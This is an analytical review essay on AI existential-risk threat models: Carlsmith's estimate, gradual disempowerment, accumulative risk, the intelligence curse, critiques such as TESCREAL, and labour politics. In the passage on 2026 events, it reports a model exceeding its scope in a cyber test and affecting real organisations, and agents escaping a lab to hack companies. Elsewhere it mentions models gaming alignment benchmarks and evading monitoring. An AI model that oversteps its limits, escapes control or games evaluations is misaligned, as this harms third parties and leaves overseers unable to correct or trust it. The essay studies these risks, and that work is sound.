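Carlsmith's calculation counts the risk as zero if any premise is false. This is reasonable because he was examining one specific worry, but it leaves out a lot. His original numbers give a 31 percent chance (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.60) that people can build these systems, have strong incentives to, and don't find safe ones much harder to make. His total includes no risk from those cases, though a government could use perfectly obedient systems to crush its opponents for good. If that happened in one in ten of those cases, it would add about three percentage points, more than half of Carlsmith's 5 percent total. The one in ten is only for illustration, but his method would give the same total if the true figure were nine in ten. Carlsmith acknowledges this limit in a footnote, which excludes scenarios in which "AI systems empower human actors in the wrong ways".

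The total also leaves out disasters that people survive without losing power. The fourth and fifth rows of the table imply an 8 percent chance that misaligned systems do more than a trillion dollars of damage and humanity then recovers. That chance is higher than the total, and an insurer or a finance ministry might care about it more. The total doesn't include a slow loss of human influence in which no system disobeys anyone, either.

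Carlsmith made no error in any of this, but it would be a mistake to quote his 5 percent as the chance that AI goes badly wrong.

### What each discipline supplied

The idea of the agent, a single system with stable goals that picks the best means to them, comes from decision theory and economics. It makes the harm look like a fault in one system's objectives. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test that is an accident, because repairing the system would remove most of the danger. But Carlsmith also used a different part of economics to argue that developers who would suffer only a fraction of the harm from a disaster have too little reason to avoid one, and that more careful developers fall behind. His fourth premise is therefore partly structural, so it's unfair to say this version of the argument ignores competition. Still, none of the six premises depends on who owns the systems or whose orders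 they follow.

The emphasis on extinction and permanent loss comes from longtermist ethics. Carlsmith loosely follows Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, so his total excludes disasters from which humanity recovers. The ethics has very little effect on the probability. Without the sixth premise, the chance that nearly everyone permanently loses power is 5.4 percent, which should alarm even someone who cares only about people alive today. Longtermism matters much more when the probability is tiny, or when a donor has to choose between AI safety and malaria nets.

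Computer science supplied the usual remedy, which is to control what a system aims for, limit what it can do, and watch it. Not everybody in this tradition trusts that remedy. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which gives the current position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI far more capable than people would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that if anyone builds it with today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. It calls for an aggressive policy response. Carlsmith uses much the same argument but started with an estimate of 5 percent, so people who share an intellectual background can reach very different conclusions about the risk.

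An author's professional training seems to have more influence on the remedies they propose. Peter Salib, a law professor, co-wrote the AI Frontiers essay, which attributes much of the danger to competition. Humans are reasonably well aligned with one another and still go to war over scarce resources, and humans and AI systems might do the same. The essay's proposed first step, which a machine-learning engineer probably wouldn't choose, is to give sufficiently capable AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and bring certain lawsuits, so that both sides gain more from trade than from violence.

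### Do today's systems fit the picture?

The same essay gives one of the clearer arguments that they don't. The classical case treats an AI's goals as a random draw from all possible goals, most of which leave no room for people. But language models learn by imitating human writing, so their goals should be roughly human. They have also become excellent at reasoning without becoming maximisers of anything. The essay cites the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who in 2024 found "grains of truth" in instrumental convergence but thought that claims of catastrophe as the default outcome were vastly overstated. Salib has also argued that a rational AI might hesitate to build a more powerful successor, because it couldn't guarantee that the successor would share its goals.

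An important caveat in the essay is that a second stage of training could pull models away from the human-like goals they picked up by imitation. In this stage, developers now reward models for correct answers to problems that a computer can check. AlphaZero learned board games in a similar way, and it plays in a style that people often find alien.

Events in 2026 supported the caveat more than the reassurance. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards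 were off, so we should not expect a rate of about one in five in ordinary use. But the testers had given the model a harmless goal, and the problem was how the model pursued it. Omohundro had described much the same danger almost twenty years earlier.

Yudkowsky and colleagues also recount how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet, worked together to acquire resources, and were hacking other companies by July. They wrote this to mark the first anniversary of a book predicting that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so they have an obvious interest in reading the events this way. The companies took the events seriously too. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) to improve safety.

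These incidents are good evidence that capable systems use harmful means to reach the goals people give them, but weaker evidence for the other half of the classical picture, a system with a lasting hidden goal of its own. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considered most current models pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones.

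In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) gave a roughly 90 percent probability that today's systems do a reasonable job of what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. RohanS still thought that misalignment would carry more than a 10 percent existential risk if this remained true, because of what systems might do on the remaining inputs. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied, without much confidence, that most of the danger comes from systems with consistent unintended goals. Where most of the danger lies affects what testers should look for. A few hundred ordinary tasks might expose a system that misbehaves all the time, unless it is hiding its goals, but will almost certainly miss one that misbehaves on one input in a million.

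Anthropic assesses its own systems against this threat model. The misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment across all contexts is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment, and that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out that Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

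In October three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

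Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

If the risk is low because the models are weak, it will rise as they improve. In November a second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, likewise thinks that AI's unreliability protects people from an AI takeover but won't do so forever. Skorburg worries more that people will rebuild human work around AI to make it reliable.

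### The charge of eugenic origins

Scholars outside the field often object to its whole approach. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many speculative claims, definitions of AI that depend on consciousness or self-awareness, and very little about politics, infrastructure or the power of large technology companies. Their sample left out books, blogs and reports, where most of this threat model developed. Carlsmith's definition doesn't mention consciousness, but the criticism about politics applies better to his six premises.

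Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres go further and criticise where the ideas came from. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Torres is a philosopher and former longtermist. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance humans with technology, and extropians and cosmists imagine new kinds of minds spreading through space. Singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon.

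According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's introduction to a paper, the values behind the drive to build artificial general intelligence come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. It says that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" helps the people responsible evade accountability. This criticism applies both to people eager to build such AI and to people who fear it. Torres, in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, traces "boosters" and "doomers" to the same origins.

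Parts of the history are well documented. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was president of the British Eugenics Society. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and Yudkowsky took part in the extropians' mailing list.

The replies dispute how much follows from this. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the label describes a real set of shared beliefs. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but they agree that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future, much as Republicans and Democrats agree on voting. Brennan objects, however, that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, when many effective altruists fear AI and have no interest in transhumanism.

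Two posts on the Effective Altruism Forum from inside the accused movements make concessions to critics. *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition* calls equating transhumanism with eugenics "farcical", but takes seriously the worry that some longtermist proposals could worsen inequality. *Remarks about longtermism*, a response to an earlier Torres essay, accuses Torres of confusing longtermism with technological utopianism, but admits that some early longtermists overemphasised the utopian part.

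The fear of losing control to machines is also older than most of these movements. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that as machines grew more capable, the catastrophe of their "dominance" came nearer. Wang doesn't offer this as a defence, and names both transhumanism and Wiener's field, cybernetics, as sources of today's AI safety culture. Transhumanists may well have turned an existing worry into a profession.

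Gebru and Torres could be right about every intellectual ancestor without making Carlsmith's first five premises any less likely, for the reason Klement gives with his example of the cat on the mat. The history could still make readers trust Carlsmith's judgment less, but he gave them a more direct reason himself. He wrote that the people he talks to most about AI risk are his friends and colleagues, and that they and he are "heavily selected" for being concerned about it. He expected this to distort his thinking in ways that were hard to correct.

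Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on the history. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises it as the claim that nobody can build a system for safety if its applications are undefined. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it has to carry, but a general-purpose AI has no such specification. Cotra, whose work at METR involves investigating AI companies, also sees a problem with testing, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on a company's alignment benchmarks may simply have learned to game them. Gebru and Torres conclude that people should question whether to build such systems at all. Cotra's more immediate demand is that companies and outside investigators publish far more of their evidence, partly so that scientists from other backgrounds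 can judge it.

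## Gradual disempowerment: machine-learning researchers borrow from social science

Carlsmith's total leaves out futures in which every AI system obeys its owner and people lose control anyway. *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025 by Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues, builds a threat model around that possibility. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well mostly because they depend on people to function. If AI becomes cheaper and better at nearly everything people do, that dependence disappears, and humanity could end up powerless.

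The group comes largely from AI research, but it took most of the mechanism in its argument from social science and very little from decision theory. David Duvenaud is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and used to lead a team at Anthropic that evaluated models' alignment, according to an interview by Wilbin. David Krueger is the AI professor who asked safety researchers why they avoided academic journals and conferences. The other four listed affiliations with a research group at Charles University in Prague, a British government research agency, the forecasting site Metaculus and two small research organisations. Nobody listed a department of economics, politics or sociology, and the group published a version of the argument, *Position* (2025), at a machine-learning conference.

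### Six claims

The argument runs as follows:

1. People live among large systems, such as economies and governments, that respond to what people do and produce outcomes they broadly want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways: deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and without meaning to, because the systems need their labour and thought.
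3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may chase the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse. A company can turn profit into political influence, and political influence into more profit.
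6. If several systems drift at once, people will probably lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and eventually perhaps even to feed themselves. That would be an existential catastrophe.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes explicit control, such as votes, strikes, boycotts and purchases, from implicit control, which nobody has to intend. A dictator who never holds an election still needs tax collectors to turn up for work and soldiers to stay loyal, and has to keep both reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit control matters more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. The claim is hard to test for the same reason. The nearest comparison is with states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. Other writers have built a threat model around that comparison.

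### From wages to votes

The argument starts with the American economy, where consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP and about 60 percent of GDP pays for labour. People are therefore both the main customers and the main suppliers, so to make money, firms mostly have to make things people want.

Kulveit and colleagues rely on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz for the claim that AI could change this. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the more complicated ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to know what to calculate. AI may be able to do both. A firm that keeps people in charge of decisions would then lose business to one that doesn't. Workers who expect to be replaced would stop training for those jobs, which would speed up the change. Unless somebody redistributed the income, household spending would shrink along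 with wages, and firms would have less reason to make what households need.

How bad this gets depends on whether people lose only their influence or also their livelihoods. If an economy grows tenfold while the share people control falls from all of it to a fifth, people are twice as rich but have lost most of their say over what the economy is for. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses have bid up the price of land and energy until food and housing are unaffordable.

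Companies that grow rich from automation can also spend money on making it popular, much as the tobacco industry influenced both laws and public attitudes for decades. But the paper's main argument about culture comes from evolutionary theory. Ideas compete to spread, and until now an idea that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear along with them. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could keep spreading such an idea without human believers.

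The paper's early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and even other companies' models now adopt this personality after a few lines of prompting. The episode did little harm, and people made Sydney famous, so it is weak evidence that culture could function without them.

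*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied real chatbot conversations for signs of "situational disempowerment" in individual users, such as coming away with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgments that are not authentically their own. It distinguishes this from the permanent, structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and doesn't count deferring to an AI as a problem in itself.

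For the state, *Gradual disempowerment* draws on Charles Tilly, who studied how European states formed. Rulers needed taxes, labour and soldiers, which pushed them towards more inclusive and responsive institutions. A government that taxes AI companies and polices its streets with machines has less need to be responsive. Elections might continue while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) develops this possibility, in which citizens keep their votes and formal authority but can no longer effectively contest a decision. In absolute disempowerment, the state treats its own population as a security risk.

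Kulveit and colleagues argue that an obvious remedy, having the state tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, would move the problem elsewhere. Citizens who used to fund the government would depend on it, giving it economic leverage over them just when it needed them least. In a forum post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit called this a shell game. People who worry about the economy count on the state to fix it, people who worry about the state count on culture, and people who worry about culture count on economics or government. He noticed the habit most in specialists who work on only one of the three. He also guessed that fewer than ten economists took the problem seriously, and thought that career and funding incentives in AI safety led people to work on more familiar risks.

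### Who would own the machines?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by someone who shares many of AI safety's assumptions, objects that the economic argument overlooks capital. If labour's 60 percent share of GDP falls to nothing, that money goes to whoever owns the machines, and by default the owners are people. Most of humanity might lose its influence, but a minority would gain it, which would concentrate power. The leaders of a few countries and companies would also have AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control themselves, and they would have strong reasons to cooperate to prevent it. The author guesses that a future in which everyone loses power even though AI systems are aligned is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

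Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this objection. They suggest that markets may move too fast for owners to follow, and that some AI systems may in effect own themselves. They also cite the English landed aristocracy, which had most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the entrepreneurs were people too, so the example doesn't show that everyone can lose power. Most of the paper's replies fail to answer the objection, though it mainly weakens the sixth claim. The other claims are less affected because an unemployed clerk whose vote no longer matters is in much the same position whether shareholders or machines have taken over.

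Another objection comes from a 2026 forum post, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, which argues that the framework assumes today's institutions are aligned enough with people to correct their own mistakes. If they aren't, the post argues, every conclusion that rests on this assumption needs to be re-examined. Kulveit and colleagues say in a footnote that they aren't claiming these institutions are just. Even so, people whom banks, police and governments have treated well can more easily accept the premise that institutions are "fairly aligned".

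### Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms

A year earlier, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) had proposed another slow route to catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* contrasts "decisive" risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society's ability to recover until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event makes the accumulative kind easy to miss.

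Kasirzadeh applies systems analysis, which researchers also use to study how failures spread through power grids and financial markets. They trace how a small disturbance passes from one part of a system to another, grows on the way, and may push the whole system past a threshold.

Her example is a "perfect storm" in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent of people own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot, and years of disinformation have left them too suspicious to cooperate. AI systems in hospitals and communications networks start to fail, and regional conflicts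 grow into wars.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario institutions break down, whereas in *Gradual Disempowerment* they may work very efficiently but no longer for people. The harms in her scenario are mostly ones the AI ethics community already studies, such as manipulation, surveillance, discrimination and job loss. If she is right, working on those problems also reduces existential risk, and the division between the AI ethics and existential risk communities makes little sense.

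The argument is weakest on whether a collapse would be permanent, since civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 became a global emergency. That explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, has a similar difficulty in using the Flash Crash of May 2010 as a precedent for gradual loss of control. Automated trading helped to wipe almost $1 trillion off American shares, but prices rebounded within half an hour. The crash does support Chin's more modest point that traders had spent years adopting the algorithms that then failed together in minutes.

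### Jedlička's criticism from sociology

Both papers borrow from social science, but Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, complains that they borrow too narrowly. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), he welcomes their attention to politics, culture and the economy, but thinks they still treat society only as something that technology acts on.

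Jedlička's main criticism is that the feedback in both papers is exclusively reinforcing. Reinforcing feedback makes a change grow, as when job losses weaken unions and weaker unions allow more job losses. Balancing feedback works against the change, as when job losses produce a protest movement that wins limits on automation.

Jedlička traces this to systems theory, one of many approaches in sociology. Systems theory describes how economies, states and cultures affect one another, but critics have complained since the 1950s that it handles conflict and deliberate action badly. Sociologists who start from conflict would expect groups with opposing interests to form and fight. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on the AI industry, opposing "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery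 in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm workers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's displaced workers are often highly skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise.

He also thinks both papers neglect how people interpret what is happening to them. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Marx predicted a conflict between workers and capitalists, and his followers used the prediction to organise one. Forecasts about AI can likewise change what they describe. A forecast that humanity will lose control might frighten people into preventing that loss, or persuade them that resistance is pointless.

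Jedlička bases his idea of a "social singularity" on this. The technological singularity is the supposed point at which AI advances beyond human control or understanding. A social singularity is an upheaval that people's expectation of that point causes, and it grows powerful enough to change how they develop, use or govern AI. It could happen years before the technological singularity and might prevent it.

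Finally, he doubts that the loss of influence would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. The European Union has stronger labour protections than the United States, and China's Communist Party keeps much tighter control over companies. He expects these differences to lead to several different outcomes, at different speeds.

### Does competition defeat resistance?

This criticism is partly unfair, because both papers include balancing forces, although those forces rarely prevail. Kasirzadeh describes protests, riots, temporary recoveries, and citizens who resist surveillance and get more of it in response. Kulveit and colleagues also expect resistance but argue that it fails. In their account, companies that refuse to replace people lose to companies that replace them, and the same happens to countries. AI also makes governments better at predicting and stopping unrest,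 and a government that steps in to protect workers may become the next threat to them.

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025), which is closely related to Kasirzadeh's work, explicitly sets aside cases where harms cancel out, such as a dramatic accident that leads to careful regulation. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, does this to explore how things could go badly wrong, as NASA does when it studies how a mission might fail. This is a good defence of a model presented only as plausible. But Kulveit and colleagues say that disempowerment is the *likely* result if these systems drift together, so they have to show that the opposing forces would usually be too weak to prevent it.

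Their argument works better between countries than within them because, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted, nobody can bind every country the way a national law can bind every firm in one. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI as mostly stopgaps without international coordination, since the strongest economies might be those whose people have the least power. On this view, the differences between Europe, China and America that Jedlička describes would not last. But that depends on how much a country loses by limiting AI, which nobody in this debate has quantified, as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also complains.

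The paper includes a simplified projection, inspired by Korinek's work with Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first and collapse shortly before automation is complete. If that is right, workers would become angry only after a strike could no longer stop production, which considerably strengthens Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Jedlička's best reply is that people act on what they expect, as American screenwriters did in 2023 when they demanded rules on AI while studios still needed them to write scripts.

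History doesn't settle whether resistance works. Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and Britain went on mechanising, so the Luddites are better evidence that people resist than that resistance succeeds. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) gives a more encouraging example, the Dutch campaign against SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud that a court halted in 2020. The paper argues that organised movements can correct automated government in ways its internal checks can't, though officials often treat criticism as a challenge to their authority. But the Netherlands lost little to its rivals by giving up SyRI, and it would find it much harder to give up an AI system that ran half its economy.

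Adding conflict to these models doesn't necessarily make them less frightening. Bales draws on work by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson to argue that inequality can lead to chronic unrest and leave governments less able to handle other harms. Jedlička accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen the people in power for decades, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt. His criticism makes the outcome less certain, but he doesn't estimate how often resistance would succeed.

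Kulveit and Jedlička both work in Prague, so geography probably doesn't explain their disagreement. Both cite the same essay by Allan Dafoe on technological determinism, the idea that technology drives social change. Kulveit and colleagues use it to argue that economic and military competition limits what societies can choose in the long run, while Jedlička uses it to define the mistake he thinks they are making. They are closer on the power of predictions than he suggests, since Kulveit and colleagues end by hoping that people who see the danger coming will act to prevent it, which would make their forecast wrong.

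## Workers' bargaining power: The Intelligence Curse and the labour tradition

Kulveit and colleagues think powerful institutions look after people largely because they need human labour. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, build a threat model on the same idea and take its mechanism from political scientists who study oil states. Drago and Laine thank David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, for reviewing a draft. Unions and socialists have worried about workers' leverage for much longer, and their analysis starts with the employer instead of the state.

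### Why oil makes citizens less useful to a ruler

Most governments live on taxes from what people earn and spend. Schools, roads and honest courts make citizens richer, and richer citizens pay more tax. A government with oil can fund itself with a few engineers, a pipeline and a port. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state, and they use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of resource-rich countries to have slower growth and more poverty. The Democratic Republic of Congo has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, but almost three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

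Some countries escape the resource curse. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Neither had changed ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers provide welfare when they fear a revolt. Norway escaped the curse because it was already a well-run democracy when it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

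Citizens therefore have economic leverage, because they bring in money, and political leverage, because they can remove or frighten the people in charge. In Oman and Norway, political leverage survived when economic leverage weakened, so anyone who argues that AI would bring a similar curse has to explain why both would fail.

In the LessWrong comments on *The Intelligence Curse*, one reader rejected the standard story, objecting that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways to compare. The series' defender replied by citing more of the literature, including the case of nineteenth-century Peru. Income from guano, bird droppings used as fertiliser, let Peru's government abolish other taxes and put off building a competent administration. This case supports the mechanism but doesn't show how often it decides a country's fate.

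### From oil to AI

Drago and Laine imagine a large office firm where an AI system can do a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80 percent less than the employee costs. At first, most firms stop hiring juniors but don't fire anyone. As the systems improve, layoffs move up through management, perhaps triggered by a recession, until only the top executives are left. Drago and Laine call this "pyramid replacement". They expect competition to speed it up, as in Kulveit and colleagues' account, and regulation, unions and cautious managers to slow it down.

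Talented outsiders also lose their chance to rise. Investors today depend on founders and scientists who are rare, hard to recognise and often more interested in their work than in money. But anyone who can pay for the computers can copy an AI scientist. People who are rich when this happens will probably stay rich, because nobody can overtake them by being clever.

Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, but if wages collapse, governments will depend increasingly on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use AI. They will then gain little by educating people. Drago and Laine use this argument to answer people who say that some jobs, such as teaching, will always need a human. Parents may well still want human teachers, but the state will no longer have a financial reason to pay them.

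The Intelligence Curse predicts that this curse will be stronger than the oil curse. Oil runs out, and an oil state still needs human soldiers and clerks. AI could replace both, which would remove the second kind of leverage. A government that can detect nearly every plot and send drones against a crowd has no need to buy off its people as Oman did. The argument depends mostly on this step, because without it a country that loses its wage taxes might still end up like Oman.

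The Intelligence Curse also proposes treating it as a warning sign when a government's revenue starts to resemble that of a resource state. Norway gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, Congo about a third from mining and Saudi Arabia 75 percent from oil. But Norway and Congo are very different countries despite having almost the same share, so the share is of little use as a warning sign unless one also knows how strong a country's institutions are.

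### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a government collects 100 units of tax a year, mostly from wages and workers' spending. Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. Revenue from taxes on wages has shrunk, revenue from taxes on AI profits has grown thirtyfold, and the government is much richer. All the figures in this example are made up.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from wages and workers' spending | 80 | 15 |
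| Tax from AI profits | 5 | 150 |
| Other tax | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 180 |
| Revenue lost if a quarter of workers strike for a year | 20% | 2% |
| Revenue lost if AI firms move a quarter of their profits abroad | 1% | 21% |
| Net gain from schooling that costs 5 and raises wages by a tenth | +3 | −3.5 |

The AI firms now have the bargaining power that workers once had. A strike that would once have caused a budget crisis now costs the government about 2 percent of its income, while a threat by the firms to leave has become very serious. Schooling, which used to pay for itself, now loses money.

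The government could easily afford the schools, since it has 80 percent more to spend, but it has lost a financial reason to fund them. Whether it funds them anyway depends on voters, habit and conscience. The example also assumes that a strike doesn't reduce AI profits. If the strikers include the technicians who keep the power stations and data centres running, the loss could be enormous. Until robots can do the technicians' jobs as well, some workers might keep a lot of leverage while most lose theirs.

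Drago and Laine want to keep people useful for as long as possible by building AI that assists workers instead of replacing them, and spreading it widely. They also want defences against engineered pandemics and cyberattacks, because they fear a disaster would persuade governments to put all AI under one authority. They admit that people will eventually struggle to compete, and hope that ownership of AI will be widespread by then. Yet earlier in the series they argue that large reductions in inequality have historically come from war, revolution, state collapse or plague, and almost never from deliberate political choice. They answer that people will acquire a share while they still have something to sell, so this would have to happen during the transition.

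### What unions fear

The AFL-CIO is a federation of American unions that represents nearly 15 million people, according to Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025). It published its programme in October 2025, and its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists eight priorities, with bargaining rights first. Much of the harm it describes could happen without major advances in AI. Employers can use software to alert managers when somebody says the word "union", keep track of "troublemakers" and arrange shifts so that workers can't organise. They can punish people for not smiling enough or for taking a bathroom break.

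This pathway differs from Drago and Laine's, in which workers lose leverage because nobody needs them. Here the employer still needs workers but can watch them closely enough to stop them acting together. This could happen much sooner, and it could also make the later stages of the intelligence curse worse, because a workforce without unions would find it harder to win a share of AI's profits while employers still needed its labour.

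The federation wants employers to negotiate with unions before they introduce AI, give notice of job cuts and let workers appeal to a human against automated decisions. It also wants unions involved in publicly funded AI research. The Stand's *Claiming workers' seat at the AI table* (2025) presents bargaining as an option the Luddites never had, and says that breaking machines didn't keep automation out. The programme doesn't mention strikes or worker ownership, and it has no plan for an economy in which employers no longer need most workers. Bargaining is a good remedy for surveillance, but workers would have little leverage in such an economy.

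Ownership is central to *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), a report that Senator Bernie Sanders's minority staff on the Senate HELP Committee published the same month. It proposes requiring large companies to give workers at least 20 percent of their stock and let them elect at least 45 percent of the board. It also proposes a tax on robots, a 32-hour week without loss of pay and policies to more than double union membership. Shares would pay workers an income even if they lost their jobs, which wage bargaining can't do. But the directors they elect could still be outvoted if they held only 45 percent of the seats.

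The report's history casts doubt on the loop Drago and Laine describe, in which powerful organisations treat people better as people make them more money. According to the report, American productivity has risen by 150 percent since 1973, while the average worker's real weekly pay has fallen by nearly $30. Union membership fell from more than 34 percent of workers in 1945 to 9 percent in 2024. Weekly pay leaves out benefits such as health insurance, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. Still, being useful evidently doesn't guarantee workers a share of the gains, and technology that keeps people useful may not be enough unless they can also bargain.

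### Capitalism and extinction

Socialist writers have mostly discussed AI as a cause of discrimination and job loss. Lovely (2024) complained in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, an essay for the American socialist magazine Jacobin, that the left had been "conspicuously quiet" about the possibility that AI could kill everyone. Lovely also knew the effective altruism movement, having volunteered for it and once received a grant from one of its funds.

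The essay connects the misaligned agent to the profit motive. An obedient AI that matched people at nearly everything would be the perfect employee because it would never tire. Employers would pay almost anything for it, so companies race to build it, cut corners on safety and leave everyone else to bear the risk. The abilities that make the system profitable would also make it dangerous if its goals were wrong. Lovely is explaining Carlsmith's second and fourth premises, which concern why people would build such systems and why they would release them too early. Lovely's later Jacobin essay *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* argues that even the first computers were built partly to discipline workers.

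Lovely's best example is OpenAI. In November 2023 its non-profit board, which had a legal duty to humanity instead of to investors, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered a job to every employee, and the vast majority threatened to accept unless Altman came back. He returned within a week, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Lovely takes this as proof that financial interests prevail. The episode should also trouble anyone who expects worker power to make AI safer, because the staff reversed the board's decision by threatening to walk out. Many of them also had a financial interest in Altman's return, since the firing had disrupted a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion.

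One objection to Lovely is that socialist states would race too. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, yet it built nuclear and biological weapons and had disasters such as Chernobyl. China's government warns about AI's effect on employment but still promotes the industry. Lovely answers that the essay describes the world as it is, where companies lead AI development. A firm that automates its workforce keeps the savings and can leave others to deal with the unemployment, whereas a government has to weigh growth and military strength against unrest. This is a reason to expect companies to move faster in peacetime, but a much weaker one when governments fear falling behind a rival. Abolishing the profit motive would therefore remove only some of the pressure to race.

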